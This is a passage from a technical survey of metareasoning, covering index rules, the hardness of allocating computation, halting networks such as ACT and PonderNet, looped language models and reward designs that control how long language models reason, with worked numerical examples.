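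Perfect knowledge of the win rate was worth about 0.083 at the start, and 14 simulations cost 0.084. About one run in 300 is tied after 14 simulations and continues. An optimal controller can therefore run computations whose total cost exceeds what perfect knowledge was worth at the start, because it compares only future costs with future benefits. It still stops with probability one.

### Why a separate score for each computation fails

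A controller would be much simpler if it could use an index rule, which gives each computation a score that depends only on the option it concerns and always runs the computation with the highest score. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that an index rule is optimal for the standard bandit problem with independent arms and discounted rewards.

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain the idea with Pandora's box, a search problem from economics. A searcher pays to open boxes, then keeps the contents of one open box. Suppose she already has a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes for a fee of 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half, box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If she could open only one more box, box 1 would add 1 on average after the fee and box 2 would add 0.6, so under the one-step rule she opens box 1 first. But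 opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, has an expected value of 11.4, against 11.3 for the reverse order.

The Gittins index of a box is the reward in hand at which opening the box would just break even. It is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the searcher correctly opens box 2 first. She stops when her best reward so far exceeds the index of every unopened box.

Hay and colleagues show that no index rule is optimal for choosing computations in general. In their counterexample, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Option C has a known value. Examining A or B reveals its exact value and costs 0.2. Solving the Bellman equation for two values of C gives these expected totals:

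| Value of C | Stop at once | Examine A first | Examine B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Finding that B is worth only 0.25 is useful when C is worth 1, because the program can choose C instead, but it is little help when C is worth 0, because C is then worse than B. The order in which to examine A and B therefore depends on C, although A and B are unchanged. An index rule cannot reproduce this reversal, because it scores A and B without reference to C.

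Pandora's box avoids the problem because the searcher must open a box before taking it. Under that requirement, the indices would be 1.1 for A and 1.35 for B, and examining B first would be right in both rows. But a chess program can play a move it never simulated.

### Approximate controllers for Go

Because they had no reliable index, Hay and colleagues proposed the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It can therefore account for the benefit of simulating the same move several times. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy did better than every alternative they tried. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so reducing the penalty for each simulation stopped helping it.

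For Go they had no prior probabilities, so they estimated the value of a simulation using upper limits that hold for any results within a fixed range. They added these estimates to Pachi, an open-source Go program, to choose which of the moves available in the current position to simulate. Deeper in the tree, the program still used UCT. It stopped searching on each turn when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns.

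On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64 per cent of its games against ordinary UCT. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when simulations were few, and the simulations it saved added little to later moves when they were plentiful. The win rate combines the effects of better selection and better timing, and Pachi had stronger engines than the one tested. Still, the match shows that a rough estimate of the value of computation can improve a working program.

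Hay later used training instead of the hand-written estimates. In his doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, he started from UCT and used reinforcement learning to adjust how a program for the board game Hex chose its computations. The trained policies beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

### How hard the best allocation is to find

In principle, a program could solve the Bellman equation for any finite problem by working backwards from the last computation, but the number of belief states grows too quickly for this to be practical. If each computation can run once and has two possible results, it is always in one of three states (not yet run, or run with one of the two results). Two computations therefore give 3² = 9 belief states, as in the example with options A, B and C, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

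A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy for Pandora's box is NP-hard when the searcher may take a box unopened. They also give a method that gets as close to the best expected payoff as the user wants, and for any fixed accuracy its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nearly optimal allocation can therefore be feasible even when finding the optimal policy is NP-hard.

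A fixed time limit causes a similar difficulty. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities and a few hours of computing time to improve their routes. With five hours, it can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six, it can save 4 units by spending all its time on the third city. Because one extra hour changes the whole plan, assigning hours one by one to whichever city gains most will not find the best allocation.

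Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of allocation is NP-hard even when the program knows exactly how much each hour will save, though it becomes easy if returns always diminish. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate is NP-hard even when each action allows only one test with two possible results. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder still. All three results assume a limit on total computation, and they don't settle the case where each computation instead reduces the program's utility.

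Lin and colleagues reach a seemingly more encouraging conclusion, that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem. The results are compatible because their controller only chooses whether to let a given planning program continue or to act on that program's current plan, rather than choosing among many different computations.

Even so, they consider optimal metareasoning impractical. Setting up the controller's decision problem may require running the planner to the end, which would already give the answer. The controller would also need to know in advance how the planner would progress. And since metareasoning takes appreciable time, deciding how to divide time between it and planning would require further computation, which would also need to be allotted time, and so on without end.

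They therefore tested controllers that look one planning cycle ahead, on simulated grids where wind affects movement. These controllers did well when planning could greatly improve the initial plan, but gained little in a test where the wind carried the agent away from its goal as it planned. Looking several cycles ahead generally worsened performance because prediction errors accumulated. A controller in a real system will thus be an approximation, whether a designer writes it by hand or trains it, as with the Bayesian metalevel policy search introduced in *Learning to select computations*.

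### Rewarding the belief or the outcome

To train a controller, a developer has to decide how to calculate the terminal reward. The metalevel decision process uses the program's own belief. The alternative is to wait for the true value, θ*, and score the action that the program chose:

$$R_{\text{belief}}(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[U(a,\theta)], \qquad R_{\text{outcome}}(b,\theta^*) = U(a_b,\theta^*)$$

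Here *a*_b is the action that looks best under *b*. According to *Learning to select computations*, the two rewards have the same expected value if the program's model is unbiased, but the belief-based reward varies less. If the program gives a statement a probability of 0.7, answers "true", and is right 70 per cent of the time, the belief-based reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on every such query. The outcome-based reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It also averages 0.4, but a developer would need about 340 queries to measure that average with a typical error of 0.05.

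The belief-based and outcome-based rewards differ when beliefs are biased. Suppose a faulty computation always moves the probability to 0.99 or 0.01, but in the wrong direction half the time. Its belief-based reward is 0.98 on every query, while its outcome-based reward averages 0. A controller that maximizes the belief-based reward will choose this computation over the unbiased one with a reward of 0.4.

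This cannot happen in the metalevel decision process that Hay and colleagues define, because the same probabilities determine both the expected results of a computation and the final reward. A computation that raises the program's expected certainty therefore also raises its expected accuracy. In a trained network, however, the weights determine how beliefs change, and the belief-based reward does not make those changes follow the evidence.

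A proper scoring rule does not solve the problem unless the score uses the real outcome. If a program reports *m* and calculates its expected penalty from its own belief, the penalty is *m*(1 − *m*) under squared error and *H*(*m*) under the log score. Both are zero when *m* is 0 or 1, so either rule rewards certainty, whether or not it is justified.

For the Montreal query, a program that lowered its estimate from 0.05 to 0.0001 for no reason would immediately improve its belief-based score. An outcome-based score would penalize it heavily if rain fell, but nobody could calculate that score until 1 January 2030. Outcome-based scoring would also make the controller's reward depend on the actual weather, which matters for whether the controller has a goal about the world. A developer who wants outcome-based rewards without the wait can train on past dates, when the weather is already known.

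## Networks trained to control their own internal computation

People wrote the formulas that chose computations in the Othello and Go programs. A developer can instead build the controller into a neural network and train it with the rest of the network. The controller reads the network's internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the input and the computation so far. This list stands in for the belief state, and the controller uses it to calculate a probability for each available choice, such as halting, running a layer again, skipping a word, calling another module or simulating a plan.

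In the simplest designs, training minimizes a loss that combines the error of the answer with a penalty for computing:

$$L = \text{error} + \tau \times \text{number of steps}$$

The developer chooses τ, the penalty for one step. The controller has no access to the error at run time, so it has to learn from many training queries which internal states tend to come before a useful step.

### Training a yes-or-no choice

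Developers usually train networks by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. This method fails when a network must choose between halting and continuing. A tiny change in a weight nearly always leaves that choice unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by having the controller choose at random, according to its probabilities, and then making the choices that worked out well more likely. The best-known version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It estimates the slope of the expected reward as

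$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - B)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid s)\big]$$

Here π(*c* | *s*) is the probability of choice *c* in state *s*, *R* is the reward that follows (usually minus the loss), and *B* is a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose a controller continues half the time, and the reward is −0.22 when it continues and −0.30 when it stops. The average reward, used as the baseline, is then −0.26. The reward is 0.04 above the baseline for continuing and 0.04 below it for stopping, so the update after either choice makes continuing more likely.

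REINFORCE needs only the probability of each choice, so it works even when the choice is to call an outside program. But its gradient estimates are noisy because the reward depends on every choice made on a query, and on luck.

Another approach makes the choice a matter of degree during training. The network runs both options and blends the results in proportion to their probabilities, so a small change in a weight has a small effect. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a small controller that decides how many times to adjust a language model's internal state before the model answers. Its decisions start as blends and gradually become all-or-nothing as training changes a setting called the temperature. In the usual form of this method, the network divides the controller's score by the temperature before converting it to a probability, so a score of 1 becomes 0.62 at a temperature of 2 and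 0.99 at a temperature of 0.2.

### Learning when to halt

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used blending to train a network to halt. A recurrent network applies the same parameters at every step, so it can run for any number of steps. Graves added a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The final answer is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. Each step's weight is its halting number, except that the last step gets the weight needed to bring the total to 1.

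Suppose the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the network's successive estimates of the probability of rain in Montreal are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05. The halting values total more than 0.99 at the third step, so that step gets the remaining weight of 0.2. The final estimate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The penalty in this design is τ times the sum of the number of steps and the last step's weight. Here that sum is 3.2. Raising either of the first two halting values slightly would reduce the last weight and therefore the penalty, so the gradient favours earlier halting. However, the penalty also jumps when the number of steps changes. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) illustrates this with a case where every halting value after the first is one third. Lowering the first from 0.33 to 0.32 forces a fourth step and raises the sum from 3.34 to 4.01. Graves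 ignored these jumps during training and treated the number of steps as fixed.

The first test of the halting unit was parity. The network received 64 numbers at once and had to report whether the count of ones was odd. Without the unit, it was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the unit and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of digits that mattered. On an addition task, the most efficient networks used about one extra step per digit.

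The networks used computation less efficiently on other tasks. On a sorting task, the error fell from about 12 to 6 per cent, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation. On a task that chained logical operations together, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation, which was the easiest case.

Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. Variable halting hardly improved their accuracy. But in the passages he plotted, the network took extra steps at spaces, commas and full stops, and none on random identification numbers, although these were among the hardest characters to predict. Allocating steps by the value of computation would give the same result, because more computation cannot reveal a random digit. A controller that took more steps wherever the prediction was uncertain would have wasted them on those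 numbers. The evidence is only a few passages, but it suggests that networks can learn to distinguish uncertainty that computation reduces from uncertainty that it does not.

The form of the penalty also mattered. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping, the networks learned to use many steps while keeping the penalty low. Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eight are zero and the tenth is 1. The network runs ten steps, but the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The tenth step has a weight of just 0.02 in the answer, but the networks made its output numbers so large that it dominated the average.

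Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, removed the blending of answers. Their halting unit gives the probability λₙ of stopping at step *n* if the network has not stopped already, so the overall probability of stopping there is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

With values of 0.3 and 0.5, and a forced stop at the third step, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. In use, the network draws a stopping step at random and returns that step's estimate. In training, it runs many steps and averages their losses with these probabilities as weights, which backpropagation can handle without any random draws:

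$$L = \sum_n p_n\, \text{error}_n + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{prior}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a distribution that the developer has chosen, which has a preferred average number of steps. If that average is ten, the term discourages always stopping after one step as well as always stopping after thirty.

In the parity task, networks with a preferred average of ten steps settled on about three. PonderNet failed only when the preferred average was roughly one. Banino and colleagues then trained networks on problems with up to 48 relevant digits and tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and used about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the original problems, while Graves's method did no better than chance. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short texts, PonderNet solved every kind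 in 1,658 steps. A similar network with Graves's method needed 10,161 steps.

### Routing and looped language models

Early-exit networks, which Banino and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, save computation by stopping partway through their layers if the answer so far is probably right. Other designs skip parts of the input. In a 2024 design for language models called mixture-of-depths, a small router scores the tokens at certain layers, and only the highest-scoring ones go through the layer. The developer fixes how many tokens go through, so the router controls where the computation goes but not the total. The network multiplies the layer's output by the router's score so that backpropagation can train the router.

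Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, apply the same block of layers to each token several times. They are the closest current successors to Graves's network. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents a family of them called Ouro, with an exit gate that uses the same arithmetic as PonderNet. Ouro adds up the exit probabilities and stops when the total reaches a threshold, rather than drawing a stopping point at random.

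Suppose a model can make up to four passes and the gate's first three values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The total probability of having exited is 0.10 after one pass, 0.55 after two and 0.91 after three. At a threshold of 0.5 the model makes two passes, and at 0.9 it makes three. An operator can therefore change how much the model computes by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

Ouro's training has two stages. In the first, the gate and the language model learn together from text, with an extra loss term that keeps the exit probabilities spread out. In the second, the developers freeze the language model and train only the gate. The gate can then change how many passes a token gets, but not what the model predicts after any given pass, so the controller is a small, separate set of weights with a known function.

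*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested Ouro's gate on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. At every average number of passes, accuracy was higher when the gate chose the number for each token than when every token got the same number. A second gate was trained, again with the language model frozen, to predict the exit one pass in advance, and it closely matched the first gate's exits and accuracy. The model's internal state therefore already contains most of the information about whether the next pass will be the last. Huginn, another looped model in the tests, exits when further passes hardly change its state, so variable depth does not always require a trained gate.

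An early exit can also affect later tokens, because each token's computation draws on stored results from earlier ones. A token that exits after two passes leaves no third-pass result for later tokens to use. *CHASE* (2026) addresses this in models with 50 to 370 million parameters by making half the positions exit early, at random depths, during training. The model learns to work around the missing results before a final round of gate training. If the gate were trained without these gaps, its loss would leave out part of the harm of exiting early.

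The gates described so far learned from prediction loss, but reinforcement learning is now being used to train looped models too. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites recent work including AdaPonderLM, which uses gates to set the depth for each token, and LoopRPT, which applies reinforcement learning during pre-training. Developers also use rewards to control the length of a model's written reasoning, where each extra step produces readable text.

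### Learning what to simulate

A controller that runs simulations chooses the content of a computation as well as its length. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, based such a controller on the metalevel decision process of Hay and colleagues. In their task, a spaceship can fire its thrusters once and must reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One part of the network proposes a thrust. Another part, the manager, decides whether to carry out the proposal or test it with a model called an expert, which predicts the result, and try again, up to ten times.

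Hamrick and colleagues trained the manager with REINFORCE on the spaceship's final error plus a penalty for each test. They trained the part that proposes thrusts by backpropagation on the final error alone. Both signals were outcome-based because they depended on where the spaceship ended up in the task's simulated world.

With five planets, a network that acted without any tests had an average loss of 0.583. A fixed number of tests reduced this to 0.117 with a good learned expert and 0.068 with a perfect simulator. The manager varied the number of tests and ran more of them in harder scenes. Its total loss, including the penalty for computing, was 11 per cent lower than that of the best fixed number with the learned expert, and 15 per cent lower with the perfect simulator. (Both figures are medians over a range of penalties.)

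The manager did less well when it also had to choose between a good expert and a cruder one that needed less computation. It used the good one most of the time, but only 9 per cent of the trained versions beat the best agent that ran a fixed number of tests. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a term in the training that rewards randomness, which led the manager to run tests even when it should have acted immediately.

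*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended the design to several thrusts in sequence. Its Imagination-based Planner can simulate from the spaceship's current position or from one it has already simulated, so it can build a branching plan. As the penalty for each simulation increased, the number of simulations fell smoothly to zero and task error rose. In a preliminary test on small mazes, a manager that could either extend a plan or return to the start came about 25 per cent closer to the best possible reward than managers limited to one of these options.

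The penalty for simulating applied only to the manager. Training adjusted the weights that determined the thrusts based only on fuel use and the final distance to the mothership. A developer can therefore confine the incentive to save computation to one part of a system, although here that part still affected the spaceship's movements by deciding when to simulate.

A network trained only to predict can also learn to choose its simulations, as the networks trained to act in the spaceship experiments did. In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained a network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had to predict the move chosen by a conventional tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. It ran only 25 simulations of its own, and a trained policy selected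 which moves to simulate.

REINFORCE trained this policy, using the fall in prediction loss as the reward. Suppose one simulation raises the loss from 0.70 to 0.72 and the next lowers it to 0.40. If the first gets full credit for everything that follows, its reward is 0.30. If it gets credit only for its immediate effect, its reward is −0.02, and training discourages it even if the second simulation depended on it. Guez and colleagues link crediting only immediate effects to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. In their tests, giving later improvements somewhat less credit worked better than giving them full credit, because it is hard to tell which earlier simulation caused a later improvement.

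The trained network solved 84 per cent of levels. Conventional tree search with the same number of simulations solved about 30 per cent using a learned evaluation of positions, and about 65 per cent when it added a learned policy. The choice of simulations explains only part of the difference. A version that chose them at random also did reasonably well, because the network had learned better ways to store and combine the results.

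*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) instead trains its agent with the game's reward. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imagined moves in a learned model of the game, and it can return to the current position at any point. The same network chooses real and imagined moves. Imagined moves receive no reward, so training makes them more likely only if they lead to better real moves.

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5 per cent of levels, against 56.7 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the model. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 261 per cent of a human player's, against 102 per cent without it. The agent also learned to abandon an imagined sequence once it reached a position it could not undo. Conventional tree search does not decide when to start again in this way. However, the number of imagined moves is fixed, so the agent never decides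 whether further planning is worthwhile.

### Training signals and what they reward

The designs differ both in how credit reaches the controller and in what earns it:

| Design | What the controller chooses | What trains the choice | Pressure on computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves | Number of steps | Prediction loss, by backpropagation | Penalty per step |
| Banino and colleagues | Number of steps | Prediction loss, by backpropagation | Preferred average number of steps |
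| Ouro, first stage | Passes per token | Prediction loss, by backpropagation | Exit probabilities kept spread out |
| Guez and colleagues | Which moves to simulate | Fall in prediction loss, by REINFORCE | None, number set in advance |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Number of tests and which expert | Error in the task, by REINFORCE | Penalty per test |
| Pascanu and colleagues | Whether to simulate, and from where | Error in the task, by REINFORCE | Penalty per simulation, for the manager only |
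| Chung and colleagues | Which moves to imagine | Reward from the game, by reinforcement learning | None, number fixed |

A network can be trained by reinforcement without a reward from events in an environment. Guez and colleagues used REINFORCE only because backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of what to simulate, and their network's sole objective was to predict the labelled move. The policy in Thinker makes similar choices in the same game, but its reward depends on what the agent's real moves achieve. For a predictor meant to have no goals about the world, the source of the reward is likely to matter more than the learning algorithm.

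Most of these experiments recorded only how many steps the controller took, whether that number rose with difficulty or fell with the penalty, and how accurate the answers were. Such results show that the controller allocates computation sensibly, but a network could do that by recognizing hard inputs, without estimating the value of the next step.

### A controller inside one network

A gate or manager is a separate part by design. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, showed that one recurrent network can learn to decide both how to act and when to plan. They trained it with reinforcement learning to navigate a spatial environment. At any point, the network could either move or run a rollout, an imagined sequence of moves drawn from its current policy.

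Each rollout takes time, and its result returns to the network as an input. If the imagined path ends well, the network becomes more likely to take it, and if it ends badly, less likely. These changes happen in the network's activity while its weights stay the same.

The trained network planned when planning helped, and its pattern of rollouts accounted for differences in how long people paused to think in the same kind of task. The rollouts also resembled hippocampal replay in rodents, in which brain cells that fire as the animal travels a route also fire in sequence when it is not travelling that route.

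The developers had to provide the option of running a rollout, but not a rule for when to use it or a manager to apply that rule. The network therefore contains a controller, even though the controller shares its weights with the policy for moving. A developer could not freeze or remove this controller separately, as they could with Ouro's gate. Because the same weights learn from both the moves and the delays, a developer also could not easily apply the time penalty to the controller alone, as Pascanu and colleagues did with their manager.

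## Language models that learn how long to reason

Reasoning language models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 use one set of weights both to do the task and to determine when to stop reasoning, as the planning network of Jensen and colleagues does. Before answering, the model writes a chain of reasoning one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the reasoning. The chain continues until the model produces this marker or reaches a limit that a developer or user has set.

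Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer then earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50. A developer who wants the model to learn an inference budget therefore has to change the reward.

### A value-of-computation reward for written reasoning

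De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the reward directly from the value of computation. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, the reward for a chain of reasoning *z* is

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \log \ell(z)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives the correct answer (with or without the chain), ℓ(*z*) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is 0.1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, 0.8 after a chain of 100 tokens, and 0.85 after a chain of 200. The reward is 0.93 for the shorter chain and 0.92 for the longer one, so the gain in probability doesn't quite justify the extra 100 tokens.

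The benefit in this formula is a logarithmic score against the known answer, so a chain that made the model confident in a wrong answer would lower the reward. A reward based only on the model's beliefs would not fall in that case. The penalty is also logarithmic, so doubling the length always subtracts 0.07, whether from 10 to 20 tokens or 1,000 to 2,000. A penalty proportional to length also worked adequately, but the logarithmic one gave a better balance when lengths varied widely.

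De Sabbata and colleagues used expert iteration, a training loop in which a model learns from the best of its own attempts. For each question, the current model writes four reasoning chains. If it gets the answer wrong, it writes another chain with the correct answer included in the prompt. A program discards the chains that led to wrong answers and keeps the remaining chain with the highest reward. Fine-tuning the original model on the kept chains produces the model for the next round, which uses another 512 questions.

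The training questions came from four datasets, with 1,024 from each: ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), GSM8K (math word problems) and ProofWriter (logical deduction). One comparison was a model that saw worked examples in its prompt. Another was STaR, which uses the same kind of loop but selects chains only for correctness. The results are averages over the four test sets:

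| Model | Prompted with examples | STaR | Value-of-computation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 64.7%, 123 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 183 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

Models trained with the new reward used 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than STaR's, and 36 to 37 per cent fewer than prompting. Their accuracy differed from that of STaR's models only within the margin of error. On MMLU, a broad exam not used in training, they used 29 to 55 per cent fewer tokens than STaR's and lost at most 1.8 points of accuracy.

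To check whether the savings came from writing less on every question, De Sabbata and colleagues compared easy questions, which Phi-2 could answer without reasoning, with hard ones. Mistral trained with STaR averaged 98 tokens on easy questions and 149 on hard ones. With the new reward it averaged 32 and 125, so most of the saving came from the easy questions. Asking for brevity did not have this effect. An instruction-following version of Llama, told to use as few steps as possible, still wrote 150 tokens on easy questions and 181 on hard ones.

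The formula's term for answering without reasoning is the same for every chain on a given question, so it never affects which chain the training loop keeps. The loop also keeps the best chain even when every chain has a negative reward, so the model never gets an example of skipping the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained Phi-2 was right 68 per cent of the time with no reasoning, while the trained version wrote 53 tokens on average and was right 62 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model had examples in its prompt, but the trained one was probably still reasoning on questions where reasoning did not help.

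Calculating the reward also requires the correct answer, which a deployed model does not have. The experiment shows that training with a reward based on a value-of-computation formula can produce reasoning of sensible length. As with the halting networks, however, the model may only have learned which kinds of question need more words.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

A simpler reward, which *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) calls a static penalty, subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

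$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda \times \text{tokens}$$

If λ, the penalty per token, is too large, the model may collapse into short, wrong answers. Suppose a model can guess in 100 tokens and be right 30 per cent of the time, or work for 8,000 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.0001, the average reward is 0.29 for guessing and 0.10 for working. Halving λ changes these to about 0.30 and 0.50. Guessing is the better policy at the higher penalty, so a collapse can mean that the model learned correctly but the penalty was badly chosen.

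Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalized length only when the answer was correct, and compared each answer with other correct answers to the same question:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{tokens} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, regardless of length. After only 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 50 per cent fewer tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. On MATH, a harder set, it used 30 per cent fewer and lost 1 per cent in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, it used 16 per cent fewer and scored slightly higher.

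Comparing answer lengths within each question keeps the penalty from falling mainly on hard questions, which need long answers. It also makes the penalty for each extra token vary between questions. Suppose α is 0.2, and the standard deviation of answer length is 200 tokens for an easy question and 2,000 for a hard one. Writing 400 tokens more than average then lowers the reward by 0.076 on the easy question and by only 0.010 on the hard one. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) ties the penalty to difficulty explicitly, strengthening it as more of the model's attempts at a question succeed.

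Penalizing length only in correct answers seems to make training more stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* credits this finding to Short-RL, a 2025 method, and treats the reason as an open question. However, a wrong answer then earns zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early on a question it cannot solve. A value-of-computation rule would stop early on such a question, just as Graves's network took no extra steps on random identification numbers.

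### A target length in the prompt

Another design makes the budget part of the question. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training question and subtracted a penalty for missing the target in either direction:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003 \times |\text{target} - \text{tokens}|$$

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1-Exact, on 40,000 math problems, each with a random target length between 100 and 4,000 tokens. If the target was 2,000 tokens, a correct answer that took either 1,500 or 2,500 received a reduced reward of 0.85.

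They then trained L1-Exact further to produce L1-Max, which treats the requested length as a ceiling. A wrong answer gets no reward. A correct answer at the ceiling gets 0.5, and the reward rises towards 1 for shorter answers and falls towards 0 for longer ones. L1-Max therefore has to decide how much of the allowed length each question needs, while L1-Exact only fits its reasoning to a length that somebody else chose.

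On math questions, the average length of L1's answers was within about 3 per cent of the target, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18 per cent, and longer training reduced it to 10 per cent. On subjects outside the training data, the average error was 20 to 40 per cent.

At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, a method that controls length by cutting reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait". L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same underlying model trained without length targets, and often used as little as half the tokens of L1-Exact. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often with long budgets as with short ones, so some of the extra tokens went into verification.

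Naver, a South Korean technology company, has used both rewards in a much larger system. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained its reasoning model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and then about 100 steps with the ceiling reward, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

L1-Exact also loses reward when it finishes a correct answer before the requested length, so it will write more than a question needs if the prompt asks for it. A one-line instruction can make the same weights reason briefly or at length. L1-Exact is good evidence that a model can follow a length budget, but it gives little reason to think that training on length creates a lasting preference for saving computation.

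### Reward for progress

A reward given only at the end does not distinguish the useful parts of a long chain from the useless ones. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divided the reasoning into segments, with a new one starting wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts the line of thought. They then rewarded each segment for its progress:

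$$r(z_j) = J(\text{answer after segment } j) - J(\text{answer before segment } j)$$

*J* is the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer at that point. To estimate it, Qu and colleagues cut the reasoning off, inserted a message that time was up, and counted how often the resulting answers were correct. If *J* is 0.2 at the start and then 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after successive segments, the progress rewards are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and 0.5.

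A model can be made to answer at any point in its written reasoning, which turns the reasoning into an anytime algorithm. Its performance profile is the success rate at each stopping point. Qu and colleagues measured this profile for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose steadily in solutions with 6 to 10 segments, but in solutions with 41 to 45 segments it often stopped rising and sometimes fell. Stopping the reasoning early and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better than continuing.

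The progress reward relies on Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption, so a segment that only prepares for a later breakthrough would earn no progress reward. Qu and colleagues therefore add the progress reward to the usual reward for a correct final answer, which also credits the preparation.

DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged 54.5 per cent on five sets of math problems before further training. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the average to 55.0 per cent, training with the progress reward raised it to 55.9, and training with a length penalty lowered it to 50.8. On the 2025 AIME, the length penalty reduced accuracy from 36.7 to 30.3 per cent.

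Qu and colleagues had warned that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can make it commit to an answer too soon, and the drop on AIME is consistent with that warning. Their own reward shortened the reasoning even though it does not penalize token use. In a related test, a different 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward needed about a fifth of the original model's tokens to reach a given accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The gains in accuracy were small, partly because the starting models had already been trained extensively.

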